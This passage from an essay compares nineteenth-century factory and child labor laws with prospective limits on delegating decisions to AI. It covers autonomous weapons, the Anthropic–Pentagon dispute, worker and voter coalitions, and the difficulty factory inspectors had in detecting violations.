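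Britain had a similar scare during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902. The journalist Arnold White reported that the army had rejected 8,000 of 11,000 volunteers in Manchester as unfit. In 1904 a government committee found no proof that the population as a whole was deteriorating, partly because recruits came mostly from the poorest families. It still recommended better care for children, and Parliament provided for school meals in 1906 and medical inspection in schools in 1907. These were welfare measures that did not limit anyone's work, so the Boer War is clearer evidence that an army's needs can lead to help for poor children than that they can lead to labor standards.

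Once a war begins, a government needs shells immediately and can put off protecting the health of future recruits. Britain suspended limits in war plants, and Germany passed a law on August 4, 1914, that allowed exemptions from its limits on work by women and young people. France loosened its rules before the Second World War began. It had introduced a 40-hour week in 1936, but in August 1938 the prime minister, Édouard Daladier, called for longer hours because Germany was rearming, and his government relaxed the limit by decree that November.

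The French 40-hour week shows that labor standards could carry a military penalty, and in that case the limit gave way within three years. The standards that lasted did so mainly in peacetime or returned after a war, as the 40-hour week did in 1946, with generous overtime. While a threat persists, labor laws seem almost unable to last if they carry a serious military penalty.

A limit on AI that is suspended during a war might be harder to restore than a labor standard. Munitions workers could return to shorter hours when the war ended, but an army that had replaced its drone pilots and targeting staff with AI would have to train new ones while still facing rivals' machines.

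Autonomous weapons also weaken the motive behind Horn's warning, because a government whose army consists mostly of machines has less reason to worry about its recruits' health or loyalty. Human soldiers and police can refuse orders and, as Kulveit and colleagues note, may overthrow a government that badly mistreats the population they come from, or stand aside while others do.

### Speed, jamming and numbers

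The military case for delegation starts with speed. Suppose an enemy gun crew fires and drives away after five minutes. Spotting the gun takes two minutes, identifying it takes two, an officer's approval takes two, and the shell's flight takes one, so the shell lands two minutes after the crew has left. If software cuts spotting and identification to half a minute in total, the shell lands after three and a half minutes and can hit the gun, even with the officer still approving the shot. But if the gun crew learns to leave after three minutes, the officer's two minutes cause every shot to miss. In the office examples, human delay reduced output by a proportion that followed the speed-up formula, whereas in combat the same delay may have no effect or may make the whole attack fail.

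A missile that appears 20 kilometers from a ship and flies at 300 meters a second arrives in 67 seconds, which leaves the crew little time to respond. Since 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has put it in automatic mode.

Jamming is a stronger reason to delegate in Ukraine. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone over a radio link, watching video from its camera, and both armies jam that link. The link is weakest near the target, where the drone drops low and the enemy's jammers are close. Engineers have therefore built drones that lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and fly the last stretch without a signal. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones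 that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. These are rough battlefield estimates, but a rise from 15% to 75% would cut the number of drones needed for each hit from nearly seven to about 1.3.

The third attraction of delegation is that it lets an army use more drones than it has pilots, which matters because an army can build drones faster than it can train pilots. When Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at their bases on June 1, 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that it had used 117 drones and as many operators. If one person could direct 20 drones, six people would have been enough. Ukraine's security service said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to finish the mission along a planned route, so the attack already combined piloting with delegation.

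Humans still control most of the process. The table compares an ordinary drone, one with an automatic final approach, and a fully autonomous weapon.

| Step | Ordinary drone | Automatic final approach | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the area to search | Person | Person | Person |
| Flying there | Person | Person | Software |
| Finding a target | Person | Person | Software |
| Deciding to strike it | Person | Person | Software |
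| Flying the final approach | Person | Software | Software |

If software takes over for the last 500 meters of a drone's 10-kilometer flight, it controls 5% of the distance and has no part in the decision to attack. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of all strikes that are fully autonomous. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites activists as saying that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in select instances in conflict zones but have not been widely rolled out. In a February 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei likewise called the weapons in use in Ukraine partially autonomous.

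The largest gain documented so far doesn't require delegating the choice of target. A rule that reserved this choice for people would still permit the automatic final approach and preserve most of its benefit. Pilots can also stay in control despite jamming. Both armies fly drones that unspool a fiber-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot block, although the cable adds weight and can snag or break. The rule would become a significant disadvantage for an army that wanted to send drones to hunt far behind enemy lines without any link, or to launch more drones than its people can watch.

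### The weapons talks and American policy

The main talks on limiting autonomous weapons worldwide take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular arms. Its seventh review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The members instead asked a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers under the convention's consensus rule, which lets a single country block an agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons.

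Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding text. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to one. A majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the objectors, but the objectors include countries whose weapons are the most important to cover. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The labor equivalent would be an agreement to keep drafting the hours convention while the largest employers were undecided about whether to obey it.

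The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Under the 2023 text, senior officials must review many kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but a commander could satisfy the directive by sending an approved weapon into a defined area where it selects its own targets. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that even the definitions are in dispute.

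The American government has pressed ahead with military AI. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt it faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). By December 2 the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Some legislators also want rules, and a Senate committee has approved some for AI and autonomous weapons, though its approval does not make them law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

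Nuclear weapons are the exception to this pattern. On November 16, 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed that the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control. Neither had to give up much, because each country has forces that could survive a first strike, so its leader loses little by taking some minutes to decide. A mistaken launch by either side's software, however, could destroy both countries.

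The statement is also narrow. It provides for no inspections and leaves each side free to use AI to detect attacks and recommend responses. A president with ten minutes to decide on an AI-generated recommendation to launch would technically make the decision, but the oversight could easily become nominal.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic allowed the Defense Department to use its Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but its terms excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute over these limits, drawing on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days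 to accept. Anthropic refused. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because it considered current AI too unreliable to power them, and it offered to help improve the technology. Amodei conceded that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". The company's limit would lose much of its justification as the software improved, just as the bank reviewer stops being worth the cost once errors become rare. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance doesn't depend on reliability, because the company considers such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

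Anthropic also said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. If that is right, the department had not yet forgone any gain when it fought the exceptions. It still had reason to fight them, because it might want the excluded uses later and did not want a supplier deciding which lawful uses were acceptable. Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military, and maintained that its exceptions concerned broad categories of use.

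Courts have split over the designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain designation 2–1. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one.

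Whatever the courts decide, the dispute shows that a limit is weak when it binds only one supplier. The department could threaten to remove Claude because it expected other companies to accept its terms, and Anthropic itself promised to help it switch smoothly to another provider. An act of Congress that reserved certain decisions for people would have removed that threat, since no supplier could have offered the department a way around it, but it would not have restricted Russia or China.

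### Weapons that states have given up

States sometimes renounce weapons even without an authority above them. In October 1995, members of the same convention that stalled in Geneva banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. If governments could give up these weapons while preparing for war, perhaps they could give up autonomous weapons too.

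Skeptics reply that the sacrifice was small. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him, and the ban still let armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Germs spread slowly and unpredictably and may infect the army that releases them. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that they could infect people over a very large area. But the United States could already attack such areas with nuclear weapons, and it had good reason to discourage poorer countries from developing a cheap substitute.

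The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and then secretly expanded its program to employ tens of thousands of people. The United States kept to the treaty and came to no harm, because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. States can accept an agreement that others may break if a breach won't leave them defenseless, but few could say that about an agreement to keep software out of air defense.

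States have also held back or given up valuable weapons. In the Second World War, Germany had nerve gas but did not use it on the battlefield, in part because it feared retaliation in kind. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and destroyed 2,692 of them. The missiles were valuable, but they made both sides less safe by shortening the time to react, and inspectors could count them. Inspectors might not be able to check a limit on software in the same way, which is a separate difficulty. The missile treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it and withdrew.

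Landmines are probably the closest precedent for autonomous weapons, since nobody decides case by case whom a mine will kill. Most countries have joined a 1997 treaty that bans mines designed to kill people, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, kept to the ban while they felt reasonably safe. After Russia invaded Ukraine they reconsidered, and all five gave notice in 2025 and had left the treaty by the end of February 2026.

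Countries might also abandon a ban on weapons that choose human targets. As long as software confuses soldiers with farmers, armies lose little by having people choose the targets. As the software becomes more reliable, the ban would put them at a greater disadvantage, and the countries under the greatest threat would have the most reason to leave. Human control over nuclear launch should last longer, because a faster decision adds little to either side's security and a mistake endangers both.

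None of these treaties restrained a signatory's civilian economy. A limit on delegation broad enough to keep governments dependent on their citizens' work would restrain it, and rival states would see their own lost output as lost military power. A rule that only judges may impose prison sentences would not cause such a loss.

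## Who demanded labor laws, and who would demand limits on AI

Even a limit that costs little and leaves a country no weaker needs people who want it enough to get it passed. In the usual account, factory workers used their unions and votes to insist on labor laws, which fits the laws of the late nineteenth century fairly well. People who lose their work to AI would find it harder to do the same. But a much more mixed group won the early labor laws, on behalf of people who could not vote.

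### The coalition behind the ten-hour day

After the Reform Act of 1832, about one man in five in England and Wales could vote. In the towns, a man had to occupy property worth £10 a year, which ruled out most mill hands. The factory acts of 1833 to 1850 limited only the hours of children, teenagers and women, none of whom could vote.

The campaign took off in Yorkshire in 1830, when Richard Oastler, an estate manager near Huddersfield, wrote to the newspapers comparing children's work in the local mills to slavery. Mill workers in the northern towns formed short-time committees, which held meetings and petitioned for a ten-hour day. Harbor, in *Why was legislation to improve factory conditions enacted between 1833 and 1850*, describes a movement that included socialists, Chartists (who wanted the vote for working men) and ultra-Tories. Michael Sadler, a Tory, led it in Parliament until he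 lost his seat in 1832. Lord Ashley, an evangelical Anglican who saw protecting mill children as a religious duty, then took over.

Landowners could easily support the movement, because mill owners would pay for a shorter day. Many also resented the mill owners for campaigning against the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain that kept farm rents high. Parliament repealed those tariffs in 1846 and passed the Ten Hours Act a year later with the votes of many landowners who had opposed repeal. Some people at the time attributed those votes to revenge, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the House of Commons had already voted for a ten-hour limit in March 1844, two years before repeal. The government reversed that vote only by threatening to resign.

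Adult men in the mills had their own reasons to want limits on children's hours. A spinner on one of the new automatic machines needed up to nine children to assist him, so a law that sent the children home after ten hours would probably send him home too. Some men also hoped for less competition. A public meeting in Leeds in 1831 resolved that a restriction would spread the work by "calling into employment many adult males". Harbor takes this as evidence that the protection of children was a pretext, which seems too harsh, because a man could want shorter hours for himself and still dislike seeing a seven-year-old work thirteen hours.

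The coalition wanted Ashley's ten-hour bill, but in 1833 the government appointed a commission on which manufacturers were strongly represented, and used its report to replace the bill with one of its own. The new law allowed mills to employ children in two shifts of eight hours, so that they could keep adults at work for sixteen. The short-time committees opposed both the shifts and the new inspectors, whom they regarded as agents of the owners. They were wrong about the inspectors, whose reports later helped to tighten the law. By 1847 a slump in trade had already shortened hours in many mills, which weakened the case against a legal limit. John Fielden, who steered the Ten Hours Act through the Commons, was himself a cotton manufacturer.

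People displaced by AI could therefore win a limit without a majority of their own, but they would need allies with legislative seats and money, whose motives could be different from theirs. Allies can also settle for less. In 1850 Ashley accepted an extra half-hour of work a day in exchange for fixed working times, although many in the movement objected, and the mill workers had no votes to use against him.

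### What votes and unions added

Parliament gave many working men in the towns the vote in 1867 and secured the legal status of trade unions in 1871. The Lancashire cotton unions then campaigned for shorter hours, and an act of 1874 cut the working week for women and teenagers in textile mills from 60 hours to 56½. In 1908, with miners' leaders sitting in Parliament, Britain limited the time coal miners spent underground to eight hours a day. This law directly covered adult men, which the campaigners of the 1830s had not dared to ask for.

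*The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2005) similarly describes humanitarian organizations as a major force behind the first British child labor laws, and unions as the main supporters of further laws in the second half of the century. It adds that unions won better labor laws through strikes and public campaigns even while few poor people could vote.

Workers didn't need the vote for the first labor laws to pass, but voting helped them extend the laws to more industries and to adult men. Strikes are harder to rule out as a necessary condition, because they made employers take workers seriously whether or not those workers could vote.

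### Families that lived on their children's wages

Workers also disagreed among themselves. Many families depended on their children's earnings. Doepke and Zilibotti cite a historian's finding that the most persistent defenders of child labor in Lancashire were working class, which embarrassed union leaders. Many parents with large families in the mill villages of the American South opposed restrictions too.

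Doepke and Zilibotti (2007), in *A Static Version of “The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation”*, show why with a simple model. An economy has skilled workers, whose children go to school, and unskilled workers, whose children work. Its output is

Y = A × S^a × U^(1−a)

where S is the amount of skilled labor, U is the amount of unskilled labor, A is the general level of productivity, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each kind of labor matters. A working child supplies a fraction of an adult's unskilled labor. Employers compete for workers, so each kind of labor earns what one more unit of it would add to output. The unskilled wage therefore rises when unskilled labor becomes scarcer.

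Suppose that a is 0.5 and that children add 50% to the labor of a family that sends them to work. If every unskilled family does so, the economy has 1.5 times as much unskilled labor as it would have under a ban. The unskilled wage is proportional to 1/√U, so a ban raises it by a factor of √1.5, or 22%. A parent who earned 100 now earns 122, but the family loses the 50 its children earned, so its income falls from 150 to 122, or by 18%.

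If half of the unskilled families already send their children to school, a ban removes less labor, and the wage rises by only 12%. Families with children in school gain the full 12%, since they had no children's wages to lose. The other families' income falls from 150 to 112, a loss of 25%. The table also includes a case in which nine in ten families send their children to school.

| Unskilled families with children in school | Effect of a ban on those families | Effect on families with working children | Effect on skilled workers |
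|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −18% | −18% |
| Half | +12% | −25% | −11% |
| Nine in ten | +2% | −32% | −2% |

Skilled workers lose in every case, because the ban leaves them fewer unskilled workers to work with. If skilled workers are a fifth of voters and everyone votes for whatever raises their own income, a ban wins a majority once more than five-eighths of unskilled families send their children to school. So support grows as fewer voters depend on what the law would ban. But the table also shows a weakness in that support, because when nine families in ten use the schools, each gains only 2% from the ban, while the remaining families lose nearly a third of their income and have a strong reason to fight it.

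The model leaves out much, including the value of school to the children and the sympathy of people who gained nothing from a ban. It also assumes that voters decide, so it cannot explain why a Parliament of landowners passed a law in 1833. It better explains why unions later came to support bans and why many poor countries still lack effective ones.

Doepke and Zilibotti give another reason why a child labor ban would last once it exists. Parents who cannot send their children to work tend to have fewer children and to educate them. Suppose half of unskilled families have done this, so their children could add only 10% to the family's labor, and the other half would have large families again if the ban were repealed. Repeal would then increase unskilled labor by 30% and cut the wage by 12%. The small families would recover some of that loss through their children's earnings but would still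 be about 3.5% poorer, so they now have a reason to defend the law.

### Who would gain from a limit on AI

Doepke and Zilibotti's reasoning can be extended to AI, which they do not discuss, by treating it as the cheap labor that a law would restrict. A limit would help people whom AI displaces, much as a child labor ban helped parents with children in school. It would hurt people who earn more or pay lower prices because of AI.

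Suppose AI lets freelance translators produce 50% more work, and the price of translation responds to supply as the unskilled wage does in the model. If all translators use AI, a ban would cut their incomes by 18%, even though each of them might complain that AI has driven down the price. If only half use it, a ban would raise the incomes of the other half by 12% and cut the incomes of those who use it by 25%. A translator's view of a ban would then depend mainly on whether they already used AI.

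A mill child's wages went to the parents, but the savings from an insurer's AI system go to the insurer, its customers and the company that supplies the system. A claims clerk who uses AI all day may earn nothing extra from it. That clerk is in the same position as a parent whose children were in school instead of at work, because AI competes with the clerk's labor without adding to the clerk's income. Most people work for somebody else, so the people who would gain from a limit could far outnumber those who avoid using AI.

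Child labor laws gained support as families stopped relying on children's wages, but reliance on AI is growing. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that 45.2% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% six months earlier. They used it for only 6.3% of all working hours, so most of them could still manage without it. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, describes a Gallup study with a stricter measure, which found that 28% of employees use AI at least weekly. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, finds that these users are more likely than other employees to hold good jobs already. If AI also raises their pay, many of the people with the most to lose from a limit will have money and connections.

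Consumers are an even larger group. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. A law that closed ChatGPT would annoy nearly all of them, but a limit on delegation needn't. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes loses nothing when a law requires a judge to decide each prison sentence. The same person might object to a broader limit that doubled the price of insurance or closed a cheap online clinic. The large number of users is therefore a serious obstacle to broad limits but hardly one to narrow limits.

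Polls of Americans are consistent with this. In October 2026, two-thirds wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less (Navigator Research, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Frequent users were more hopeful about AI, but 62% still wanted more regulation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

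These majorities are far larger than any the short-time committees could have shown Parliament, but respondents gave up nothing by stating an opinion. The pollsters did not ask whether people would pay more, or wait longer, to have a person decide. "Human control" could also mean only a stop button. AI is still a minor issue for most voters. In the Navigator poll, 21% put it among their top five priorities for the president and Congress, three times as many as in December 2025, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. A politician who lowers grocery prices by letting companies automate might well keep those voters.

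Worry about jobs is less common than unease about AI in general. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers fear technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, may share this fear. He told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the highway day and night, and that he had no way to control it (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

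Public demand for limits may be weaker outside the West. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, though worry was high in Western ones. That makes a worldwide limit harder to win than the American polls suggest.

A constituency also has to be able to act together, which was much easier for mill workers than it would be for people who lose work to AI. Mill workers shared buildings and streets, and could see whose children came home exhausted. A translator in Leeds, a paralegal in Ohio and a graduate in Delhi may all lose work to AI without ever having met. The graduate may not even know, because a company that decides not to hire this year doesn't notify the people it would have hired.

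### Strikes by people nobody needs

Mill workers without a vote could still stop the mills. In August 1842, during a wave of strikes over wages and the right to vote, crowds in Lancashire and Yorkshire pulled the plugs from factory boilers to stop the engines. The strikers won little directly, and nobody can say how much the strikes influenced the Factory Acts of 1844 and 1847. But because the mills could not run for long without workers, owners and ministers had a reason to care how angry the workers were.

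In *Losing Leverage*, the law professor Cynthia Estlund explains that employees have this kind of power when they can easily find a similar job and their employer would find it expensive to replace them. Their position is weak when most of them would find it harder to replace the job than the employer would to replace them. Anything that makes workers easier to replace weakens their position, whether it is a contractor, a factory abroad or a machine.

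Suppose workers strike over a demand that would cost their employer $3 million, and the strike costs it $1 million a week. An employer who expects the strike to last more than three weeks saves money by giving in. If software can keep enough of the business running to cut the loss to $200,000 a week, the employer can hold out for fifteen weeks before the strike costs as much as the demand. Few workers can go that long without pay. And if the software performs well during the strike, the employer may not take everyone back.

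Estlund argues that a realistic option to replace employees weakens them even if the firm never uses it, just as workers' ability to form a union can raise wages at a firm without one. Her example is American employers, who may permanently replace workers who strike over pay. Nearly all other rich democracies forbid this. Since the 1970s, American employers have more often replaced strikers or threatened to, which has helped make strikes rare in American companies and has discouraged workers from joining unions.

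Estlund thinks it plausible that replacing workers reduces their power, but she has not tested this. She also notes that past machines created new and usually better jobs, and that people with scarce skills keep their bargaining power. If AI leaves enough work that only people can do, those who do it could become harder to replace and more powerful. For example, an AI company's few remaining safety engineers might be able to strike very effectively, but they would be a small group with quite different interests from the people who had left.

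Kulveit and colleagues use the same reasoning when they claim that governments look after people they depend on. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that this dependence helped make states more inclusive. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments' investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and most women over 30, after more than three years of war in which it had depended on conscripts and on women in munitions plants.

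AI could make a government less dependent on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and police all at once, and better surveillance may let the government stop protests before they form. Citizens might still vote, but if the government ignored the result, refusing to pay taxes or serve would put less pressure on it.

Retired people are a partial counterexample. They cannot strike, and they pay little tax on wages, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because retired people vote in large numbers. Perhaps people who lost their work to AI could protect themselves this way. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its main oil fields, and it has remained one despite its oil revenue. These cases show that votes can be powerful without a threat to stop working. But retired people vote in elections that workers also want to keep, and the Norwegian government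 still needs its people's labor and taxes. No modern democracy has yet faced a situation in which neither employers nor the state needed most of its adults.

The early factory acts protected six-year-olds, who had no power, but they don't settle whether people displaced by AI would get similar protection. The children had protectors with power and secure positions. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would eventually weaken the voters, officials and professionals who might protect the displaced. This is a reason to seek limits early, while the people who want them still have bargaining power.

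### Writers, dockworkers and data centers

Some workers have already used their power this way. About 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike on May 2, 2023, and stayed out for 148 days. Under their agreement with the studios, text produced by AI does not count as literary material, so a studio can't give a writer an AI draft and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. A studio may not require writers to use AI, and must tell them when material it gives them came from AI. Writers may choose to use AI if the studio agrees.

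Most of this protects pay and credit. The agreement does not stop a studio from using AI to choose which scripts to film, which is the more important decision. Its staffing rules come closer to a limit on delegation. A studio must generally employ at least six writers on a series of 13 or more episodes, unless one person writes every episode. That reserves jobs for people but doesn't require them to do any particular share of the writing.

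The writers succeeded when AI could not yet write a film that people would pay to see, so the studios still needed them. The case shows that workers can win terms on AI before it can replace them, which supports Estlund's analysis more than it refutes it. The agreement lasted three years, until May 2026, so the writers have to defend these terms repeatedly as the software improves.

American dockworkers won something closer to a ban on automation. On October 1, 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association closed the main ports from Maine to Texas for three days, until employers agreed to a pay rise of 62% over six years. The two sides reached a deal on automation in January 2025. Their contract, which runs until September 2030, keeps an existing ban on fully automated terminals and on machines that work without any human interaction. Ports may add partly automated cranes but must provide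 jobs for dockworkers alongside them.

This limits delegation because it forbids machines that do the work with nobody involved. Like a labor standard, it also binds competing ports along a whole coast, so Savannah cannot take business from Charleston by automating first. But it reserves jobs for people and does not stop ports from delegating most decisions. A port may let software plan where every container goes, as long as a person still takes part in moving it.

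The dockworkers also had unusual power. A few tens of thousands of them can hold up a large share of a country's trade, and perishable cargo such as bananas would spoil before an employer could train replacements. Few groups of office workers could do comparable damage in three days. Even dockworkers have sometimes sold their right to resist machines. In 1960 the union on the Pacific coast accepted mechanization in return for about $5 million a year for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. That was a reasonable bargain for its members, but it means that people who want humans to keep making decisions can't count on a union to refuse a good offer to hand those decisions to AI.

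Voters took a different route on November 3, 2026, when they decided local measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ruddock (2026) counted votes in 13 states in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. The industry's opponents won everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio towns that banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts of power and five that banned all data centers. Some of the votes elsewhere were only advisory.

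The organizers formed a constituency, which the people in the opinion polls had not done. Neighbors of a proposed data center can identify one another, meet in a school hall, and point to what they object to. In Ohio, the bipartisan group Conserve Ohio supported charter changes in ten towns and villages, and all ten adopted them. Political groups funded by AI investors and executives spent millions on the elections but achieved little. Candidates noticed, and Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Many other issues also influenced those elections, especially the cost of living.

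None of these measures limited delegation. Granville, Ohio, banned data centers, but a bank there can still let software in Virginia decide all its loans. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that voters were mostly angry about utility bills and pollution. A company that paid for its own power plant and used less water might satisfy many of them. Enough local bans could make computing more expensive everywhere, but probably not by enough to keep people in charge of decisions. If the cost of a given level of AI performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, a 20% rise in the price of computing would delay the decline by less than four weeks.

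The votes could still matter as part of a larger coalition. Landowners in the 1840s did not need to care about spinning mills to vote for a ten-hour day, and people who dislike the noise of a data center might vote for a candidate who also wants judges, rather than AI, to decide prison sentences. The coalition would have to write the limit on delegation into its program, because otherwise its members could get everything they asked for without limiting delegation.

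Once a limit passes, it can also create its own defenders, as the child labor ban does in the model. American rules require at least two pilots on an airline flight, although software can do much of the flying. The rule keeps thousands of pilots in work, and their union campaigns against proposals to leave one pilot alone in the cockpit. Like the spinners of Leeds, its members have mixed motives, since they want safe flights and also want to keep their jobs. The same process can create opponents of limits. A hospital that has dismissed its radiologists and rebuilt its departments around AI will oppose a law that requires it to hire them back, and so will patients who are used to getting results in an hour.

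## Detecting violations in a factory and in an automated decision

A limit achieves little if nobody can tell when a firm breaks it. Skeptics of the comparison with labor standards are largely right that nobody can tell from a refused loan whether a person or a program refused it. They often contrast this with a child at a spinning machine, whom an inspector could see. But the factory laws that mill workers fought hardest for limited hours, and mill owners broke those limits for years in front of inspectors who could not prove the violations.

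### Ages and hours after 1833

The Factory Act of 1833 gave Britain its first professional factory inspectors, four men for 3,000 to 4,000 mills. An inspector with 1,000 mills who visited three every working day would have needed more than a year to visit them all. The inspectors' assistants had no power to enter and inspect a mill until 1844. According to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, the inspectorate was far too small to enforce the law, and owners widely evaded it.

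The most urgent task was to keep children under 9 out of the mills and to hold those under 13 to about eight hours a day. Anyone could see the children, but their ages were hard to verify because England did not register births until 1837, and many parents did not know a child's age or lied about it for the wages. *A History Of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1903) describes the evidence inspectors had to work with. Families produced pages from Bibles with altered dates. The Act required medical certificates that children had the strength and appearance of a nine-year-old, but cow-doctors and dentists signed some of them. Parents sent an older child to the doctor and a younger one to the mill with the certificate. A boy in Glasgow collected certificates from one doctor after another and sold them for a shilling or two each. The inspectors eventually chose the surgeons themselves,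 and in Manchester had them visit the mills to compare duplicate certificates with the children. Even the census of 1851 probably missed many working children.

Hours were harder still to check, as Leonard Horner, the inspector for the Manchester district, told a House of Commons committee in 1840. Rival owners would notice a mill running late because it had to light its lamps, but a neighbor could not tell whether a particular child inside had worked eight hours or twelve. Horner said that "the lights in the window will discover the one but not the other."

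Horner thought that about nine mills in ten kept to the Act's twelve-hour limit for teenagers, but he considered its eight-hour limit for children impossible to enforce properly. The same four men enforced both rules in the same mills, so the contrast is good evidence that visibility matters. The evidence is imperfect because the children's limit was also more of a burden. An owner who obeyed it had to find extra children to cover the rest of the day, and some mills could not get enough.

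### Ten hours' work in a fifteen-hour day

After 1847, lamps burning in a factory at eight in the evening no longer proved that teenagers were working illegally, either. The Ten Hours Act limited women and teenagers to ten hours' work a day, but it left in place an older rule that let those hours fall anywhere between 5:30 in the morning and 8:30 at night. Men's hours had no limit. An owner who wanted to run the machines for fifteen hours could keep the men throughout and bring in women and teenagers to help them in staggered turns, an arrangement known as the relay system.

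Parliament had tried to prevent this in 1844 by counting everyone's hours from the moment the first young worker started in the morning. In a Commons debate on March 14, 1850, recorded in Hansard, the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, described how one manufacturer got around the rule. The manufacturer divided his workers into six groups and started them all at six in the morning. After a token amount of work, five of the groups left and came back at different times later in the day. One girl went home to bed, while another, who lived miles away, waited in an eating-house. According to Marx, some mills had 12 to 14 groups whose members kept changing, and some owners moved young workers from one factory to another during the day.

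To prove that a girl had worked eleven hours, an inspector had to know where she was for up to fifteen hours. If he found her at a machine at seven in the evening, the manager could say that she had rested all afternoon. In the spring of 1849 Horner reported that 114 mills in his district were using relays. Most ran for 13½ hours a day and some for 15, and he admitted that he could not verify that the women and teenagers inside worked only ten. An owner with more than a thousand workers had told him that under such a system he would have "no difficulty in cheating you, if you were actually living in the mill".

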